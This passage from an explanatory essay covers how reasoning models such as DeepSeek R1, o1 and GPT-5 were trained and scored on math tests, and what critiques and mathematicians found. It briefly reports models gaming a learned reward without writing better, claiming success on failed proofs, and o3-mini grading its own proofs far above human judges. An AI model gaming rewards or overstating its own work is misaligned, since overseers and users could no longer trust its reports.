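Take a smaller group of 8 solutions, of which 2 are correct, and ignore the reward for layout. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, so the mean is 0.25. Each correct solution is 0.75 above the mean and each wrong one is 0.25 below it. The standard deviation is √((2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²) / 8), which is √0.1875 or about 0.433. Each correct solution therefore has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433, about −0.58. (If all eight solutions also earned the layout reward, every reward and the mean would rise by the same amount, and the advantages would not change.)

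A correct solution counts for more when it is rare. If only one of the eight is correct, its advantage is about +2.65. If all eight are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that question. The method therefore needs questions that the model already gets right some of the time, which is one reason researchers disagree about whether it adds new ability or makes existing ability more reliable.

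Every token in a solution gets the same advantage. If the model makes an error, corrects it and reaches the right answer, training reinforces the whole text, including the correction. This is probably how self-correction spread. DeepSeek never instructed the model to double-check its work, but during training the model's solutions grew much longer and the word "wait" suddenly became more common.

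A run of lucky guesses could make the model worse, so DeepSeek limited how much each update could reward a change in a solution's probability. It also penalised the model for drifting too far from a recent copy of itself, and replaced that copy every 400 steps.

DeepSeek ran this cycle on 32 questions at a time for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempted solutions. R1-Zero's single-attempt accuracy on the AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Accuracy jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum solution length to about 65,000 tokens. Pretraining had finished before this cycle began, so the 62-point gain must have come from the later training and the longer solutions it produced. No published result for o1 separates the effects of pretraining and later training as clearly.

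R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed English and Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek started again from the pretrained model and first trained it on a few thousand readable examples. That version scored 59.0 percent on the AIME. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 74.0 percent. After further training on about 800,000 examples and a last round of reinforcement learning, R1 scored 79.8 percent.

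### Why 64 attempts added only nine points

A developer can also raise a finished model's score by using more test-time compute on each question, and one of the simplest ways is to take a majority vote over several sampled answers. With 64 samples per question, o1's AIME score rose from 74.4 to 83.3 percent, o1-preview's from 44.6 to 56.7 percent, and GPT-4o's from 9.3 to 13.4 percent. GPT-4o with 64 samples still scored far below o1-preview with one, so voting cannot explain the gap between chat models and reasoning models.

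Voting helps only on questions where the right answer is already the model's most common one, and it can do harm on others. If a model makes the same mistake in half of its samples and finds the right answer in a fifth, a single attempt has a one-in-five chance of being right, while a vote has almost none. In biology, voting lowered o1's score slightly, from 69.2 to 68.4 percent.

The AIME has two versions each year, and 83.3 percent corresponds to 25 of their 30 questions. OpenAI did not publish o1's success rate on each question, but an invented example shows how its totals could arise. Suppose o1 was right in 88 percent of attempts on 25 questions and in 6 percent of attempts on the other five. Its average single-attempt score would be (25 × 0.88 + 5 × 0.06) / 30, or 74 percent. The vote would get the 25 right and the other five wrong, for a score of 83 percent. Ten thousand samples would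 give the same score, because a wrong answer would be even more certain to win on the last five questions.

When OpenAI used a trained scoring program to choose among 1,000 samples, o1 averaged 93 percent, or about 28 of the 30 questions. The program could pick a right answer that appeared in only a few samples, so it probably found some right answers that had lost the vote.

With an answer key, one can also count every problem that a model solves at least once in repeated runs. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* does this for 32 runs of GPT-5, which together solved 46 percent of the problems. That is a useful estimate of what the model can occasionally do, but a user without the key would not know which of the 32 answers to believe. Even two runs can solve more problems together than either does alone. GPT-5 Pro solved six Tier 4 problems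 in each of two runs, and eight in total.

The other way to use more compute is to produce longer chains of thought, which a test's token limit can cut off. In November 2025, Epoch AI raised its limit for FrontierMath tenfold because models were increasingly running out of tokens. Scores from before and after the change are not strictly comparable, although Epoch reran some of the best models.

### Why checkable subjects gained most

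Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*, a newspaper article from October 2026, gives the usual explanation that mathematical answers are right or wrong, so models can learn from their mistakes. A program also has to be able to check the answers millions of times with little computation, and a lot of mathematics can't be checked this way. DeepSeek's training set had 26,000 mathematics questions, some at the level of international Olympiads, but it left out proofs because their correctness was too hard to determine.

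A program can run tests to check whether a software repair works, but the tests take a long time, so DeepSeek did relatively little reinforcement learning on software engineering. It reported no large improvement there over V3, its chat model.

Writing can't be checked against a stored answer, so DeepSeek trained a separate model on another language model's judgements to predict which of two replies was better, and rewarded R1 according to its predictions. A model trained this way can learn to earn higher rewards without writing any better. DeepSeek saw this happen when it trained for too long, so it used these rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final round.

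Each round of reinforcement learning in R1's training mostly improved what it rewarded, and comparing scores between rounds comes close to an experiment. The round aimed mainly at reasoning raised R1's AIME score by 15 points, from 59.0 to 74.0 percent, but raised its score on AlpacaEval, in which a language model compares replies to ordinary requests, by only about 6 points. The final round, which added the preference rewards, raised the AlpacaEval score from 62.1 to 87.6 percent and the AIME score by less than 2 points. The AlpacaEval jump is harder to trust because one language model supplied the preferences for training and another judged the replies, and both may favor replies that people would not.

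DeepSeek rewarded R1 for matching the final answers to competition problems and for choosing the correct option on science questions. AIME and GPQA are marked the same way, which makes the gains on them less surprising. OpenAI and Google probably used similar methods, and if so, their models were also trained on the format of these tests. Such training explains less of the rise on FrontierMath, because its problems were new.

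### Where the tests stand in 2026

When FrontierMath came out, the mathematician Terence Tao thought AI might not be able to solve its hardest problems for several years. When Epoch added Tier 4 in July 2025, the best score was about 5 percent. Across all attempts, models had solved three problems, partly by relying on assumptions they had not properly justified. According to 量子位, Epoch's website suggested that AI might not be able to solve some of the problems for decades.

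On one tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's math test, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think scored 10 percent and GPT-5 Pro 13 percent. By January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 31 percent, compared with 19 percent for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*. GPT-5.4 Pro then scored 38 percent, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. OpenAI, which funded the test, had access to 28 of the tier's 48 unpublished problems, but GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the 20 that Epoch had withheld (55 percent) than on those 28 (25 percent). There are too few problems to tell whether the difference is real, but the results give no sign that access helped.

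By then, OpenAI had found more errors in the test than it expected. Epoch AI began an audit in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 looked for suspect problems and mathematicians reviewed them. In May 2026, Epoch announced that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A corrected version followed in June and addressed errors in 42 percent of the full set. In Tier 4, Epoch fixed 12 problems and removed seven, leaving 43 in that tier.

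Scores on the corrected set were much higher. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports about 75 percent for GPT-5.5 and 88 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The corrections must account for some of the jump from GPT-5.4 Pro's 38 percent on the old set. If no model could get credit for any of the 19 faulty problems, that 38 percent would amount to about 60 percent of the sound problems. That assumption is probably a little too strict, but the estimate suggests that the models of 2025 were better at this mathematics than their scores implied.

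In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the company's newest model scored 97.6 percent on the corrected Tier 4, which matches 40 of its 41 unpublished problems. Astra also solved the one problem that no model had solved before. The problem's author, Jay Pantone of Marquette University, said earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was quite close to his own. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it was now too easy for its scores to distinguish the best models.

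Older tests now barely separate the top models. On GPQA Diamond, OpenAI lists Astra at 96.0 percent and five other models between 92.6 and 95.3 percent, a spread of about seven questions. OpenAI's table no longer includes the AIME. Epoch has moved on to questions with no known answer. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models 68 open problems, with a budget of $300 per problem, and required proofs in Lean. Astra solved two, and the other four solved none.

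## What did the academic critiques of reasoning models show?

Between October 2024 and June 2025, researchers tested whether models' high scores came from reasoning. They changed the details of familiar questions, had people mark proofs, compared trained models with their untrained versions, and made puzzles steadily longer. They found real weaknesses in the models of the time, though these were usually narrower than the papers' titles and abstracts suggest.

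### School problems with the details changed

GSM8K is a public collection of more than 8,000 grade-school word problems that need only the four operations of arithmetic. By 2024 the best models got about 95 percent of them right, but the questions might have been in their training data. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of the questions into templates whose names and numbers could be changed without changing the steps of the solution. They made 50 versions of each question and tested 25 models, including GPT-4o, o1-preview and the smaller reasoning model o1-mini.

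The team, most of whom worked at Apple, also made the questions longer. In one, the task is to find the price of a 60-minute phone call that costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. The longest version adds a second price cut after 25 minutes and a discount on bills above $10. In another set of questions, the researchers added a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit small. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

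| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two clauses added | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b-it (small open model) | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that language models cannot reason logically and instead imitate steps from their training data. Gemma's results fit this hypothesis fairly well, but o1-preview's do not, because it did slightly better on questions with two extra clauses than on those without them. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge this in the paper's appendix, but in the abstract they say only that performance deteriorates as questions get longer.

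The best-known objection is statistical. As Mirzadeh and colleagues report, Desi Ivanova and two co-authors argued in 2025 that many of the drops from the original questions to the altered ones were too small to be meaningful, because the original score rests on only 100 questions. For example, o1-preview dropped 3.3 points, from 96 to 92.7 percent, but a model with a true success rate of 92.7 percent would still get 96 or more out of 100 about one time in seven. Mirzadeh and colleagues conceded that their results are not significant under Ivanova's assumptions. They replied that those assumptions are wrong for reasoning, because someone who understands a question should get every version of it right, so a score should hardly vary when only the names change. That is a reasonable standard for a perfect reasoner, but people also make slips, and their paper has no scores from schoolchildren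 for comparison.

The objection doesn't explain the effect of the irrelevant clauses, which lowered o1-preview's score by 15 points. Some of those questions are odd, though. One asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The intended answer is $60, but o1-preview and o1-mini both left out the donated items and answered $39. A pupil might do the same, assuming that the teacher mentioned the donations for a reason. Other mistakes are harder to excuse. One question gave today's prices, mentioned that they were 10 percent lower last year, and asked for today's bill, but o1-preview calculated last year's.

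By October 2024, the claim that models fail when a question gets a little longer was already false of the best reasoning model. Irrelevant remarks did lower o1-preview's score, but less than GPT-4o's. The paper tested no newer models. I expect later models would do better, since they solved much harder problems, but a high score on FrontierMath does not prove that a model will ignore irrelevant information.

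### Proofs marked by people

*Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested models on full proofs, unlike tests that use altered school problems, which still have a final answer that a program can check. It used the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, whose entrants qualify partly through the AIME. The researchers began testing within hours of the problems' release in March. Each model tried every problem four times. Two judges, from a team of four with national-team or team-selection experience, marked each solution out of 7, for a maximum total of 42.

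Problem 5 shows why a proof is much harder to produce than an answer. The task is to find every positive whole number k for which this calculation gives a whole number for every n: raise each entry in row n of Pascal's triangle to the power k, add up the results, and divide by n + 1. Row 2 is 1, 2, 1, which gives 4/3 for k = 1, 6/3 = 2 for k = 2, 10/3 for k = 3, and 18/3 = 6 for k = 4. Row 3 also gives whole numbers for k = 2 and k = 4. These results suggest that the answer is "all even k", and that guess would earn full marks on a test like the AIME. Row 2 is enough to rule out every odd k, but proving that every even k works for every row is most of the problem, and no model averaged more than 0.3 points out of 7 on it.

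The researchers later added newer models, and also asked language models to mark the solutions. These are average totals out of 42:

| Model | Marked by people | Marked by o4-mini | Marked by o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 12.6 | 12.0 | 18.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 13.8 | 19.6 |
| o3 | 9.1 | 13.2 | 20.4 |
| o4-mini | 8.0 | 15.9 | 21.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (original) | 2.0 | 6.4 | 19.3 |
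| o1-pro | 1.2 | 12.8 | 19.3 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 11.1 | 19.5 |

The four best models earned most of their points on Problems 1 and 4, the easiest two. Of the other seven models' 168 solutions, one earned full marks. o3-mini, which had scored 87 percent on the AIME, got about 2 percent here. When it graded its own solutions, it gave them more than twenty times as many points as the human judges did.

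Petrov and colleagues found that human contestants usually know when they have failed, whereas every model solution ended with a claim of success except two attempts by o3 at Problem 2. Models often called a crucial step trivial, or checked a few small cases and asserted the general rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro cited theorems that the judges could not find. QwQ, a smaller Chinese model, correctly worked out that all even numbers satisfy Problem 5, but gave only "2" as its boxed final answer.

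The researchers attributed the models' habit of boxing a final answer to training that rewards a single answer in a fixed place. That explanation is convincing and probably covers some of the other failures too. If training rewards a guess from small cases as much as a proof, it does little to teach a model the difference.

Petrov and colleagues concluded that models had severe limitations in rigorous mathematics and that substantial advances would be necessary. The evidence for the limitations was strong, even though six problems are too few to rank the models closely. The best reply to the second conclusion is that the advances came within months. The May version of R1 scored six times as much as the original, though the comparison is imperfect because the May version came out after the problems were public and its solutions were not fully anonymous to the judges. In July OpenAI claimed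 a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 GPT-6 Astra proved two open problems in Lean. The paper's description of what models can do was out of date by the end of 2025. Its warning about models' claims of success remains more relevant, since a person or a program still has to check the proof.

### New ability, or the same ability more often?

A model trained by reinforcement learning on checkable answers learns nothing from questions it never gets right. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore asked, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, whether this training gives a model any ability that its pretrained version, the base model, lacked.

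They measured this with pass@k, the share of questions that a model gets right at least once in k attempts. Researchers draw n samples for each question, where n is at least k, and count the number c that are correct. They then compute the chance that k samples picked at random from the n include a correct one, and average it over the questions:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If one of four samples is correct, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or one half.

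A base model can do much worse than its trained version at k = 1 and still overtake it when k is large. For example, a base model might answer each of ten questions correctly in 10 percent of attempts, while the trained model answers six of them correctly in 90 percent of attempts and never solves the other four. With one attempt per question, the trained model is expected to solve 54 percent of the questions and the base model 10 percent. With nine attempts, the trained model is expected to solve about 60 percent and the base model 1 − 0.9⁹, or about 61 percent. With a hundred attempts, the base model is expected to solve nearly all of them, while the trained model still solves about 60 percent.

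Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems that include pictures. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, as they trained it with the group-relative method that DeepSeek used for R1. Omni-MATH and MATH500 are both collections of contest problems, and MATH500 is the easier one.

| Training | Omni-MATH test, 1 attempt | Omni-MATH test, 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts |
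|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Training nearly tripled the model's single-attempt score on Omni-MATH but slowly reduced the number of problems the model could solve at all. On the AIME 2024, a trained version of the same model solved 19 of the 30 questions at least once, while the base model solved those 19 and four more.

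When k is large, a model can reach correct answers by luck. Random guessing would find the answer to about 64 percent of AIME questions in 1,024 attempts, the number used for that exam. Models do not guess at random, but luck could still raise their scores, so Yue and colleagues read the working behind correct answers to the hardest questions. With one unclear case left out, the base model had at least one sound solution for five of six such AIME questions, and the trained model for four of six. The programming results are better evidence than these small numbers, because a program that passes every test is very unlikely to be a lucky guess.

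The authors concluded that current methods make a model more efficient at finding solutions it could already produce, but don't create new kinds of reasoning. They contrasted this with distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's written-out solutions. A distilled version of a similar small model beat its base at every value of k, the number of attempts allowed per problem.

Their own tables don't support their claim that base models overtake trained ones on every benchmark. When they compared six training methods, all the trained models were slightly ahead of the base model on MATH500 at 256 attempts, and three were ahead on the Omni-MATH test. The base model's lead became clear only as training continued.

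It is also uncertain how far results from small models carry over to o3 or GPT-5. The 450 training steps in the table amount to about 460,000 attempted solutions, compared with 5.3 million for R1-Zero. Yue and colleagues also capped each attempt at 8,192 tokens, an eighth of R1-Zero's final limit. They left open whether much more training would eventually take a model beyond what its base model can do.

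Two months later, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) provided some evidence on larger models by comparing reasoning models with their chat versions. Both had the same total number of tokens, so the chat versions could make more attempts. The two kinds of model solved about the same number of problems on MATH500, but the reasoning models solved more on AIME 2024, and their lead was larger on AIME 2025.

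The researchers could not tell whether the newer exam needed more reasoning or had leaked less into the training text. Human contestants did better on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 one, while the models did worse, which suggests that the older exam had leaked more. If so, memory had helped the models on the older questions, and the newest exam, which favours the reasoning models, is the fairest comparison. The chat versions had also had some later training, so this comparison differs slightly from the test that Yue and colleagues ran. The dispute continued with *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), whose title contradicts Yue and colleagues' conclusion.

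The finding matters less to users than it seems, because a user who asks once depends on the model's single-attempt success rate. If training raises that rate from 1% to 90% on a question, the model becomes useful for that question, whether or not this counts as a new ability. The finding would matter more if it meant that training could achieve only so much. OpenAI and Google have not released the base models behind their best systems, so outsiders cannot check whether those base models could have produced the proofs of 2026 given an enormous number of attempts.

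### Puzzles that grow longer

Most of *The Illusion of Thinking* concerns four puzzles that the Apple researchers could make larger without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, using a third peg as a spare and never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. To move n discs, the player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disc, and then moves the n − 1 back on top of it. One disc takes one move, and each added disc doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n discs need 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Eight discs need 255 moves, ten need 1,023, and fifteen need 32,767.

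Shojaee and colleagues mainly tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, DeepSeek's R1 and V3, and o3-mini. They asked for a complete list of moves 25 times at each puzzle size, and a program checked every move. On the smallest puzzles, the non-reasoning versions did at least as well as the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did clearly better. Beyond some size, both kinds scored close to zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight discs.

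Two findings seemed especially damaging. As puzzles approached the size at which a model failed, the model wrote shorter chains of thought, though it had plenty of tokens left. The models also failed at about the same size when the prompt included a method for solving the puzzle. The researchers concluded that the models do not develop general reasoning beyond certain levels of complexity and may be meeting "fundamental barriers".

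Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied within days that the models had run out of room to write. The reply credits Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, with most of the writing. It allows about ten tokens for each move, so the arithmetic is easy to check:

| Discs | Moves | Tokens for the list of moves |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
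| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

The models had a limit of 64,000 tokens, so the list of moves for thirteen discs could not fit, and the list for fifteen would have needed five times the limit. Shojaee and colleagues accepted the concern and removed everything above twelve discs from a revised version of their paper. But the models were already failing at eight discs, where the list takes only 4 percent of the limit. An earlier draft of Lawsen's reply had put the largest puzzle that would fit at six or seven discs, which matched the failures, but it assumed that a model writes out the whole list again after every move. Commenters pointed out that models do not do this, and Lawsen corrected the draft.

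The revised reply argues that models choose to stop early. It cites a Twitter user's rerun in which a model wrote that the pattern continued and that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. That may explain some failures on large puzzles, but it explains the eight-disc failures poorly. Shojaee and colleagues found that the first wrong move typically came at about move 40 or 50 out of 255, whereas a model that only stopped early would leave an incomplete list with no wrong moves.

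Occasional errors on individual moves better explain part of the collapse. A model that gets each move right 99 percent of the time will complete a five-disc puzzle in 73 percent of attempts, an eight-disc puzzle in 8 percent and a ten-disc puzzle almost never. A graph of those scores would look like a sudden failure of reasoning, even though the model's accuracy per move stayed the same.

Shojaee and colleagues tested a version of this idea by rerunning R1 with no randomness in its choice of tokens. R1 still failed, slightly sooner than before. But this result rules out only errors caused by that randomness, since a model's most likely next token can also be wrong. Their better evidence is that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made its first mistake before move 50 with twelve discs, yet got past move 100 with ten. A constant error rate would produce that difference only by chance.

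Lawsen was right that the original study included river-crossing puzzles with no solution. In these puzzles, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is also there. This is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, so a model that correctly said so would have scored zero. Shojaee and colleagues now count only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. The correction doesn't change their main result, because models mostly failed with three pairs, a puzzle that takes eleven moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made a mistake as early as the fourth move, which neither the token limit nor a long run of small errors can explain.

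Lawsen also asked several models to write a short program that prints the Tower of Hanoi solution for fifteen discs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for firm figures. The Apple team replied that such programs are standard and probably appear in the training text, so writing one shows little about reasoning. That seems right, but it also weakens their own finding about supplying the method, because if the models already knew the method, describing it gave them no new information.

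To answer this, the researchers repeated the experiment with a less familiar puzzle about swapping coloured checkers, and again saw no improvement. They say the model only needed to carry out prescribed steps. But the pseudocode in their appendix is a search procedure, in which the model tries the possible moves one after another and backs up when it gets stuck, so the model still has to do nearly all the work of finding a solution.

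Both sides reran the tests on models from the first half of 2025, so their results do not show where newer models fail. Any model or person that has to write out every move will fail at some size, since the Tower of Hanoi with twenty discs takes more than a million moves. The eleven-move river crossing is the test worth repeating on each new model, because it is too short for its length to explain a failure.

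### How a puzzle became evidence of a stall

The title and abstract of *The Illusion of Thinking*, the Apple paper that Gary Marcus cited against GPT-5, encouraged a broad reading. The abstract refers to a "complete accuracy collapse", while the warning that the puzzles are a narrow slice of reasoning appears after the conclusion.

The river-crossing results partly support his argument about unfamiliar problems. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that models failed there because the web has few examples of the puzzle with many pairs. The Tower of Hanoi fits his argument less well. It is one of the most familiar puzzles in computer science, and the models could write a program to solve it, but they struggled to carry out a long procedure without a mistake. That is a serious weakness in a system meant to work alone for hours, but it is different from being unable to handle anything new.

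These critiques are not evidence that progress had stopped, which would require comparing older and newer models. Where the papers allow that comparison, the newer models usually did better. Irrelevant clauses lowered o1-preview's accuracy less than GPT-4o's, the May version of R1 wrote better proofs than the January version, and reasoning models solved larger puzzles than chat models before failing.

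The critiques included some pessimistic forecasts. Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote that more training data would not help models reason better, partly because practice on questions with one added clause had not helped a small model, Phi-3.5, with questions that had two. In the same paper, however, o1-preview handled two added clauses without difficulty. OpenAI had already found some way to train this skill that worked better than Phi-3.5's practice on near-copies of a question.

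## What did mathematicians who used the models report?

Mathematicians who tried reasoning models on their own work in 2024 and 2025 generally found that the models drew on a very wide range of literature but were unreliable. They also found that the models became much more useful over those two years.

In September 2024, Terence Tao, a Fields Medalist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), gave o1 a hard problem in complex analysis. He reported that o1 could reach a correct, well-written solution if he gave it a lot of hints, but that it did not find the main ideas itself and made some real mistakes (reposted in Willison, 2024). He compared the experience to advising "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student". Earlier models had seemed to him closer to an incompetent one.

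Many people took this as a general rating of o1. In an Atlantic interview the next month, reprinted in UCLA Faculty Association's *Tao on AI* (2024), Tao said that they had misread him and that he had not meant o1 equaled a graduate student in every way. He also changed the phrase to a "static simulation" of a graduate student, since a real student gets better with advice.

o1 did better when the task was mainly to find the right theorem. On one such question it identified Cramér's theorem and gave what Tao called a perfectly satisfactory answer, where an earlier GPT model had mentioned some relevant concepts and made up the details.

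Kevin Buzzard, who works on formal proof in Lean at Imperial College London, looked at language models' answers to the December 2024 Putnam exam, a contest for North American undergraduates. In April 2025 he wrote that the answers he had seen were "abysmal", and he argued that models needed a trusted program to check their proofs.

### The Berkeley meeting

In May 2025, Epoch AI brought about thirty mathematicians to Berkeley, California, for a weekend to finish writing the problems for FrontierMath's Tier 4. They tested their drafts on o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model. Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI* made the meeting famous, largely through the account of Ken Ono, a number theorist then at the University of Virginia. Ono gave o4-mini a problem that he said experts in his field would recognise as an open question. The model spent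 two minutes on the literature, tried a simpler version of the problem, and had a correct answer in about ten minutes, which Ono called "frightening".

Calling Ono's problem an "open question" is probably an overstatement. Epoch's rules, listed in *Mathematicians interact with AI, July 2025 update* (Asok, 2025), required each problem to have a definite answer that a computer could check, and the magazine says that the attendees were devising problems they could solve themselves. Ono's question may well have had no published answer, but he must have had some way of knowing that o4-mini's answer was right.

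Asok wrote his post, with help from five other mathematicians, partly to correct the press coverage. Scientific American had described the meeting as a clandestine gathering of thirty of the world's most renowned mathematicians. According to Asok, Epoch had advertised it on social media, most of the attendees came from California, and they were self-selected by their interest in AI.

Asok agrees that the models solved some of the draft problems, but people who read the working sometimes found that a model had solved a much simpler related problem with the same answer. Results varied by field. In combinatorics, the models handled standard methods well but got stuck on problems that took several steps and some ingenuity, even when given the first steps. In algebraic geometry, a model could respond differently to the same problem when it was stated in terms of shapes rather than algebra, though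 specialists switch easily between the two. The models could not draw a simple knot diagram and work with it. Stories about solved problems also spread between groups during the weekend, which Asok thinks made the successes seem larger.

Ono's own later account is milder. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), he says that o4-mini could get a research-level problem wrong, but that it discussed the problem sensibly and "knew the right papers". He says it would take three months to a year to reach that level of conversation with a beginning graduate student. By then Ono had left for Axiom Math, an AI company where he earns a salary and owns shares. The job could make him more enthusiastic about AI, but it also gives him a business reason to point out chatbots' mistakes, because Axiom develops tools that check proofs.

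### One lemma in nine prompts

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, writes in *The QMA Singularity* that GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, supplied one step he and Freek Witteveen needed for a proof about quantum computing in September 2025. His case is unusually easy to follow because he published every prompt he used.

The proof concerns a verifier who uses a quantum computer to check evidence from someone untrustworthy, and who occasionally makes a mistake. Witteveen and Stacey Jeffery had shown that June how to reduce the chance of rejecting a true claim to roughly 1/e^(eⁿ), where n is the size of the problem. (For n = 3, that is about one in 500 million.) Aaronson and Witteveen wanted to prove that no method that treats the verifier as a black box could do better.

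They had reduced this to a question about a large matrix whose entries vary smoothly as a parameter, θ, goes from 0 to 1. The largest of the matrix's characteristic numbers, called eigenvalues, is the highest probability of convincing the verifier. They had to show that this eigenvalue could not start near 0 and then stay extremely close to 1 over a long range of θ.

Aaronson began with an easier question about ratios of polynomials and made it harder over the next three prompts, until it concerned the largest eigenvalue of a matrix. The model answered confidently, but its answer did not depend on the size of the matrix. In his fifth prompt Aaronson pointed out that this contradicted Jeffery and Witteveen's theorem, and in the sixth he explained why the size had to matter. He then asked for references. They seemed to cover only low-degree ratios of polynomials, and in the eighth prompt he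 objected that the largest eigenvalue is not one. In reply, the model suggested looking at this sum instead:

1/(1 − λ₁) + 1/(1 − λ₂) + … + 1/(1 − λ_N)

Here λ₁ to λ_N are the eigenvalues. For a small matrix with eigenvalues 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the sum is about 5.8. If the largest eigenvalue rises to 0.999, the sum rises to about 1,004, so a huge sum means that an eigenvalue is very close to 1. Unlike the largest eigenvalue, the sum is a ratio of polynomials of limited degree, and known theorems restrict how such a function can start small and then stay huge.

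In his ninth prompt, Aaronson asked about a step he did not follow. He and Witteveen then checked the argument without AI. The model had taken less than half an hour to suggest the sum, and Aaronson thought he and Witteveen would have needed a week or two to solve the problem. But he had to know enough to reject the earlier answers, and somebody who had not read the June theorem might have accepted the fourth.

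Several specialists wrote in to say the sum is closely related to the Stieltjes transform, a standard tool in the study of random matrices. Aaronson conceded that it should have been obvious to him. He added that a machine that supplies the ideas a researcher should have had is still "a really huge freaking deal", because it speeds up discovery. Within days a reader, Phillip Harris, proposed multiplying the terms (1 − λ) instead of adding their reciprocals. In the small example, that product falls from 0.25 to 0.0005 as the largest eigenvalue rises. The product is a plain polynomial, and Aaronson expected it to simplify the proof and settle a question the paper had left open. He offered to make Harris a coauthor.

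### An open problem solved, and a false result

A month later, Ernest Ryu of UCLA used GPT-5 Pro to get a larger result about a method that Yurii Nesterov published in 1983 for finding the lowest point of a function. The method works like a ball that gains momentum as it rolls into a valley. Mathematicians knew that the ball's height approaches the minimum, but nobody had proved that if the valley floor is flat, the ball settles at one spot instead of drifting forever.

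According to OpenAI's *How GPT‑5 helped mathematician Ernest Ryu solve a 40-year-old open problem* (2025), Ryu worked on the problem for about twelve hours over three days and tried nearly a dozen approaches. Jang and Ryu (2025) report in *Point Convergence of Nesterov's Accelerated Gradient Method* that about 80 percent of the model's arguments were wrong.

The successful idea is short. For any spot on the valley floor, one can define an energy that never increases as the ball rolls. Suppose that the ball keeps coming back close to two spots, a distance D apart. Subtracting the second spot's energy from the first's cancels most of the terms. What remains shows that the ball's squared distance to the first spot minus its squared distance to the second must approach a single value. This difference is close to −D² when the ball is near the first spot and close to +D² when it is near the second,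 so D must be zero and the two spots are the same. Ryu and several others in the field had tried the problem before and missed this idea.

The two accounts differ on how much of the proof came from the model. OpenAI says that the crucial suggestion was wrong as written, that Ryu developed it on his own, and that GPT-5 could not write a complete proof. Jang and Ryu credit ChatGPT with the final argument. They also report that GPT-5 Pro later produced a correct proof on the third try from a single well-written prompt. That prompt included the starting point of the successful idea, which is to compare two possible resting places.

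The paper prints the chat log from that later test, and the proof in it appears to have a gap. The model subtracts a running total from its energy and then assumes the result cannot fall without limit, which requires the total to stay finite. Elsewhere in the paper, Jang and Ryu say existing techniques cannot establish this for Nesterov's method, and they suspect it may be false. Their own proof avoids the issue.

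Jang and Ryu did miss a different error. The first version of their paper also claimed partial results for a ball with weaker friction. The model produced the argument, and they checked it less carefully because it was a side result. The argument was wrong and could not be fixed, so they withdrew it, and they describe the episode as a cautionary tale.

### Where the accounts agree

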